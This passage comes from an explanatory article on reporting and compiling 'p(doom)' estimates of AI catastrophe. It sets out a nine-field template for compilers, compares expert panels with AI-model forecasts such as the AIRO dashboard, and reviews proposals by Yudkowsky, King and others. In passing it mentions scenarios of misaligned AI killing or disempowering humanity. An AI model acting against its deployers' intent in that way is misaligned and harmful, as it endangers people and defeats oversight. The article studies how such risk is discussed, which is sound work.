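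A person's estimate may not be the cause of their policy views, though. Someone who dislikes regulation might find a low estimate easier to believe. People with very different estimates can also support similar policies. Huang rejects predictions of doom, yet he told the same interviewer that AI companies shouldn't release systems they don't have under control.

A p(doom) figure that conveys only one bit of information isn't very useful if the conversation stops there. The post's author replied to critics that "40%" sounds clear, so people don't notice that they have understood it differently, whereas nobody thinks that "I'm worried about AI" explains everything. Another person in the discussion, who had taken part in the 2022 forecasting tournament, said that arguing about a precise version of p(doom) had been frustrating but had revealed that the participants mainly disagreed about whether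 AI would transform the world this century at all.

Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about regulating AI. He compares predictions made as small talk to snack food, "addictive but hardly nutritious".

Timothy Gowers took other people's alarm about AI as a reason to study the subject. He used to worry more about climate change, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed and that he had thought much less about AI risk than about the climate. He read their arguments rather than adopting their numbers, and found that his own objections had been what he calls layer-1 arguments, which occur to everybody at first and already have well-known replies. He remains too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk.

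He also agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. He calculates that if they could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The result is the same whether the chance starts at 5% or 50%, so he could decide that the work was worth doing without settling on a p(doom).

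## How to compile and report a better list

The Forecasting Research Institute's blog post *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives Dario Amodei's estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But the Axios article it links to gives no deadline, and its headline describes a different outcome, things going "really, really badly".

Anyone can make this mistake, even the staff of the institute, which writes precise forecasting questions professionally. A writer who has only a name and "25%" must supply the outcome and deadline from memory. A compiler can prevent this by keeping both next to the number.

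### A procedure for compilers

A journalist or wiki editor could work in this order:

1. Decide who belongs on the list before looking up anyone's number. A rule such as "the chief executive and chief scientist of the ten largest AI companies" brings in people who never go on podcasts, and it stops the compiler from adding someone because their figure is striking.
2. Find what each person said and save a copy, because people delete posts and news sites edit stories. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a page of news items that bear on AI predictions, has a quotation and a link to an archived copy for each item.
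3. Fill in the nine fields described below.
4. Keep the people who declined to give a number, with their reasons.
5. Group the entries by question. The four questions that Globaia's source uses, which run from AI killing everyone to things going very badly, are a good start.
6. Within each group, list people alphabetically and report the lowest and highest figures. Give a median only if everyone answered the same question with the same deadline, and never average across groups.
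7. Email each person their entry and ask whether it is right. Someone who would ignore a request for a new estimate may still correct a wrong one.

The nine fields are:

- Exact words: the sentence with the number, and any sentence that qualifies it.
- Question asked: what the person was responding to. Jan Leike's 10–90% means less once a reader knows that his interviewer had just suggested the same range.
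- Outcome: what has to happen for the estimate to come true.
- Horizon: the date or period by which it has to happen.
- Condition: anything the person assumed, such as that somebody builds superintelligence.
- Date spoken: when the person said it, or the publication date, labelled as such, if that is all the compiler has.
- Type of figure: an estimate (20%), a range (5–50%), a bound (more than 10%) or a comparison (less likely than an asteroid strike).
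- Stated reasoning: how the person got the number, if they explained it.
- Other figures: earlier or later estimates by the same person, with their dates and questions.

Compilers should write "not stated" or "not checked" instead of leaving a cell empty, because a reader can't otherwise tell whether the person gave no deadline or the compiler never looked for one. These labels also show the next editor which entries still need checking.

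Statements by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind show why step four matters. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, quotes his reply to an interviewer who asked for his p(doom). He declined because he wasn't sure enough of his answer, and because he thought the habit of asking people for quick guesses makes the numbers seem more important than they are. Yet The Jerusalem Post reported that he has also put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. A good entry would include both the figure and the refusal, so that readers can see how worried he is and that he is reluctant to give a number.

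### Five entries rebuilt

The table below applies the template to five people on Wikipedia's list, one for each type of figure and one who gave no figure.

| | Bengio | Legg | Hubinger | LeCun | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure on Wikipedia | 20% | c. 5–50% | >10% | <0.01% | >0% |
| Exact words | "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic" | "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" | "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" | "Big enough to take seriously" |
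| Question asked | Not checked | How likely is human extinction from badly done AI? | None; he was supporting Coxon's claim | Not checked | Not checked |
| Outcome | "Catastrophic", undefined | Human extinction | Death of all humans | Not checked | Not checked |
| Horizon | Not stated | One year after something like human-level AI | September 2036 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Condition | None stated | Something like human-level AI exists | None stated | Not checked | Not checked |
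| Date spoken | July 2023 (published) | 2011 (published) | 8 September 2026 | By April 2024 | October 2025 (published) |
| Type of figure | Estimate | Range | Bound | Comparison | Words only |
| Stated reasoning | 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade; over 50% chance that AI or people turn it against humanity | Doubts that anybody has a good estimate | Nobody has a plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Not checked | Not checked |
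| Other figures | Not checked | Not checked | Risk from present models is "low" (2026) | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust (2026) | Not checked |

Hubinger's and Legg's estimates belong in the group for AI killing everyone, and Bengio's belongs in the group for things going very badly. LeCun and Altman gave no number, so they go in a separate group. Hubinger's and Legg's estimates still can't be combined into a median, because Hubinger's covers the ten years from September 2026 and Legg's covers the year after human-level AI arrives. Wikipedia puts all five entries in a single column, but readers can't directly compare any two of them.

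In the row for reasoning, Bengio's two inputs multiply to more than 25%, which is higher than his answer of 20%. If he was multiplying, he must have included at least one more step with a probability below 80%, perhaps the chance that an attack on humanity succeeds. An interviewer could ask him what that step was.

### A caption for a news story

Few newspapers will print a table with ten rows. A story that mentions Hubinger and Bengio could use this caption instead:

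> Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of AI turning out "catastrophic" at about 20%, with no deadline. These are two people's judgements about different outcomes, and they don't show what most AI researchers think.

The caption doesn't rank the two men, because nobody can tell from these figures which of them is more worried. If there is room for only one sentence, the writer should cut one man and keep the other's outcome and deadline.

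### What the extra work costs

A full rebuild of Wikipedia's list would mean filling in nine fields for each of 39 people, or 351 cells. At half an hour per person, that would take one editor about twenty hours, and somebody would have to repeat part of the work whenever one of those people said something new. Wikipedia also prefers secondary sources, such as news reports, to a person's own posts, so an editor may need to find and cite both.

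The longer table is also hard for readers to use on a phone, and its groups are small. Someone who only wants to know what Hinton thinks will probably go to a shorter list with fewer details, which defeats the purpose of the longer one.

A compiler with little time could keep four fields in the list (exact words, outcome, horizon and date spoken) and put the others in a linked file. Recording these four would have prevented most of the mistakes in the coverage of Hubinger's post, and the institute's mistake about Amodei.

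### Asking the same people the same question

A compiler who wants comparable estimates has to ask everyone the same question, as the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school does with economists. Editing can't make old quotations comparable, because they were answers to different questions.

The centre regularly polls over 80 economists on its US and European panels. In May 2026 it asked the US panel to vote on three statements about AI. One was that AI use over the next ten years would substantially increase unemployment rates in advanced countries. The results page names all 45 members, with space beside each name for a vote, a confidence rating and a comment, and links to each member's past votes. Four members, including the Nobel laureates Abhijit Banerjee and William Nordhaus, are marked "Did Not Answer".

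The centre also gives its terms fixed definitions, which nobody has done for "doom". An effect is "substantial" if it is large enough to matter for the behaviour involved. It is "measurable" if its direction is clear but experts might disagree about whether it is substantial.

Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that almost two thirds of a panel of economists were uncertain about a statement on unemployment, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. Panelists could answer "uncertain", so nobody had to invent an opinion.

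Those results weight each answer by the member's confidence, so an economist who reports a confidence of 8 counts as much as two who report 4. This would be risky for p(doom), because people such as Roman Yampolskiy and Marc Andreessen, who are nearly certain in opposite directions, might outweigh everyone who admits to guessing. The Clark Center also publishes unweighted results, and a panel on AI risk should at least do the same.

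The comments can reveal faults in the question. Erik Hurst and James Stock pointed out that workers who lose their jobs to technology often stop looking for work, so official unemployment figures don't include them. An economist could therefore expect AI to put millions of people out of work and still vote against the statement. On a p(doom) panel, someone might similarly write that extinction is unlikely but permanent dictatorship isn't.

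A panel on AI risk could ask the same 50 people one question every January, such as "What is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans by the end of 2050?" If someone's answer rose from 5% to 15%, readers would know that the question hadn't changed, which they can't know for most people on Wikipedia's list.

The Forecasting Research Institute already has something close to this, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth round, in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The experts gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. These are group figures, so they can't replace a list for readers who want to know what particular people think.

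### Should the experts give their names?

When a list gives names, readers can check what each person knows, who employs them and whether they have changed their mind. Journalists can ask them to explain their estimates. The people listed may also take more care over an answer that will stay publicly linked to them.

Researchers at AI companies may worry about what colleagues, investors or lawyers will think if their names are published with their estimates. If Jacob Coxon is right that insiders sound calmer in the press than in private, they would give a named panel lower estimates than they privately hold. Other researchers might refuse to join.

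The usual anonymous alternative is the Delphi method. As IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains, experts rate each risk anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see how the others reasoned and can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the method with 272 experts. But readers must trust the organisers to have chosen the right people, and can't set aside answers from anyone with a financial interest.

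A panel could combine the two by asking each member for a public answer under their own name and a secret one used only in the group's median. If the secret median were 20% and the public one 10%, that would be good evidence for what Coxon says.

### Asking AI models about smaller disasters

The dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026 is called the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO. (Harford, who reports that Philip Tetlock is part of the project, calls it the Automatic AI Risks Outlook.) Its forecasters are AI models:

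1. The institute picks the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of how capable AI models are, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.
2. Each week, every model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).
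3. The institute publishes each model's forecast and the median of the four.

In AIRO, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table gives the medians from 10 September 2026, next to the expert panel's answers to similar questions.

| Deadline | AI causes a catastrophe: AIRO | AI causes a catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe from any cause: AIRO | Catastrophe from any cause: experts |
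|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | | 0.04% | |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

Harford reports the models' figure for AI by 2050 as less than 5%, while the institute's launch post gives 6%. He may have used a later weekly run.

The models' estimates cover four deadlines, so a reader can work out how the estimated risk from AI changes over time. It is 0.01% in the first year, then about 0.14% a year until the end of 2030, 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% a year for the rest of the century. The estimated annual risk is therefore highest in the 2030s and 2040s, which a single p(doom) could not show.

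AIRO also covers smaller harms, such as damage from cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics, and incidents with misaligned AI. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which values a life at $2.2 million. A forecast for that threshold could come true without anybody dying, so a journalist shouldn't report it as a forecast of deaths. Only forecasts for the lowest thresholds are likely to be checked against events within a few years.

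The Delphi study grades harm differently, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Its scale includes numerical thresholds, such as a million deaths, but also "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", which can't be measured in deaths or dollars. Including such outcomes makes the scale broader but leaves more room to dispute whether a forecast came true.

AI models now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that people still need to learn how much worse the models do on unusual ones. He starts with conditional forecasts, which AIRO also uses. For example, each model forecast how capable the best AI would be in March 2027, then estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if the result was at the high end of that forecast. The estimated risk was 1.42 times as high under that condition, or about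 0.67% instead of 0.47%. In March 2027, anyone will be able to check how capable AI has become, but not whether the risk rose by that much.

AI models' estimates also vary less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports language models' answers to a question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The mean answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%.

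The models' answers may agree because they are correct, or because the models were trained on much of the same text, including years of articles in which somebody gives a p(doom) of 10%. In the second case, adding more models would add little independent evidence, just as adding more newspapers that quote the same expert would.

The 2050 estimates from AIRO's four models ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But all four models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, which both have a financial interest in how dangerous people think AI is. There is no evidence that either company has trained its models to give convenient forecasts, but adding models from other companies would be a sensible precaution. The institute describes automated forecasts as a supplement to asking people.

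### Naming the event instead

Isaac King, who wrote *Stop talking about p(doom)*, would drop the term. He would name the exact event, such as AI killing everyone within ten years, when talking to people who understand probability. He would use ordinary language with everyone else, for example "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

King points out that campaigners got the world to take climate change, nuclear war and asteroids seriously while mostly keeping explicit probabilities to academic work. Most people find it strange to put a percentage on such risks, and they also find the idea that AI might kill everyone strange. He expects that hearing the two together will put people off both.

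One reader objected that if you only call AI risky, people will reply that every technology is risky and we are still alive. The reader argued that you can't answer them without talking about probabilities. King replied that the other person has then brought up probability, so you haven't framed the discussion around it.

The events of September 2026 gave each side some support. Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", almost the words King had recommended, and reached a very large audience. But many of the headlines that followed were about Hubinger's 10%, which suggests that journalists will look for numbers even when campaigners avoid them.

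A compiler can easily follow King's advice for people who understand probability by replacing the heading "p(doom)" with a description of what each group of entries is about, such as "chance that AI kills everyone".

### Asking which policy would prevent extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose figure of more than 95% is among the best known, doesn't like the question either. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he compares the number to "some sort of weird astrological sign". He argues that people with the same number may expect completely different things to happen, and that most people have no training in giving probabilities. He also wants estimates to depend on what people do about AI, and avoids forcing his own intuitions into numbers. Wikipedia's entry for him leaves all of this out and has no date.

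He would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. One reader's answer showed that their hopes depend on how much it costs to build dangerous AI, which nobody could have learned from a percentage. If human-level AI needs models far larger than today's, the reader would want a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States. If a training run costing less than $50 million is enough, the reader thinks that perhaps no policy would work.

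Other readers on LessWrong had several objections:

- The question doesn't specify whose policy it means. It could be a UN treaty, a US regulation or a decision by the heads of the leading AI companies.
- Several policies might each be enough, in which case none of them is necessary. One reader suggested asking for "a minimal sufficient policy" instead.
- "Prevent" could mean reducing the chance of extinction to 10%, 1% or zero, and each would need a different policy.
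- A person's preferred policy follows from their beliefs about AI, as their p(doom) does, so the question still doesn't get at those beliefs directly.

Two readers argued about the third objection. One compared the question to asking how to fix a door, where "replace the hinge" is a good answer without a probability. The other replied that predicting the future is much harder, and imagined someone in 1920 asking for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. It would be more useful to ask which policies best support peace, and how.

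The LessWrong post concedes that Yudkowsky's question is harder to answer, because most people already have a rough sense of how likely doom is but few have a policy ready. The question therefore suits a long interview but not a table column. The answers also couldn't show how opinions are distributed or how they change from year to year.

The post suggests a smaller change, asking for two probabilities. One is the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. The other is the chance of doom overall. The first depends on how dangerous the technology is, and the second also depends on how well people handle it. A reader warned that somebody would inevitably quote the first number as if it were the second. A list with a field for conditions would make this less likely.

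Rob Bensinger already tried asking two questions in a 2021 survey of about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been, in one question because humanity did too little technical safety research, and in the other because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. In 2023 he made a much more detailed chart of people's views, which the LessWrong post calls too complicated for regular use.

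### Why not just say "worried"?

One reader of the post suggested asking people whether they expect everyone to be dead within the next few decades because of AI. People could then answer "probably not" or "it depends" without having to give a number.

People mean different things by "probably not". The post recommends giving a range instead, such as "somewhere between 5% and 20%", because everyone then uses the same units and nobody has to pretend to be more precise than they can be. Numbers also let readers catch contradictions, such as a higher figure for extinction than for existential catastrophes as a whole. Readers couldn't catch this if someone only said they were "very worried" about extinction and "worried" about existential catastrophes.

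A regulator can also compare a number with a risk threshold, which isn't possible with a word like "worried". IDM reports that many systems for managing risk treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would normally make precautions compulsory. Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years comes to about 5% over five years if the risk is constant, so that minimum alone wouldn't reach the threshold.

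Another reader thought that numbers add less clarity than this suggests, because a probability summarises a person's thinking as an average summarises data. Two people whose data average seven will assume they agree, even if their data have nothing in common. The same reader avoids putting numbers in LessWrong posts because about half the comments would then be about the number.

The objection applies to a percentage given on its own. An entry such as "5–20% that AI kills everyone by 2050, mainly because companies are racing" still fits on one line, and it lets readers discuss the outcome, the date and the reason as well as the number.
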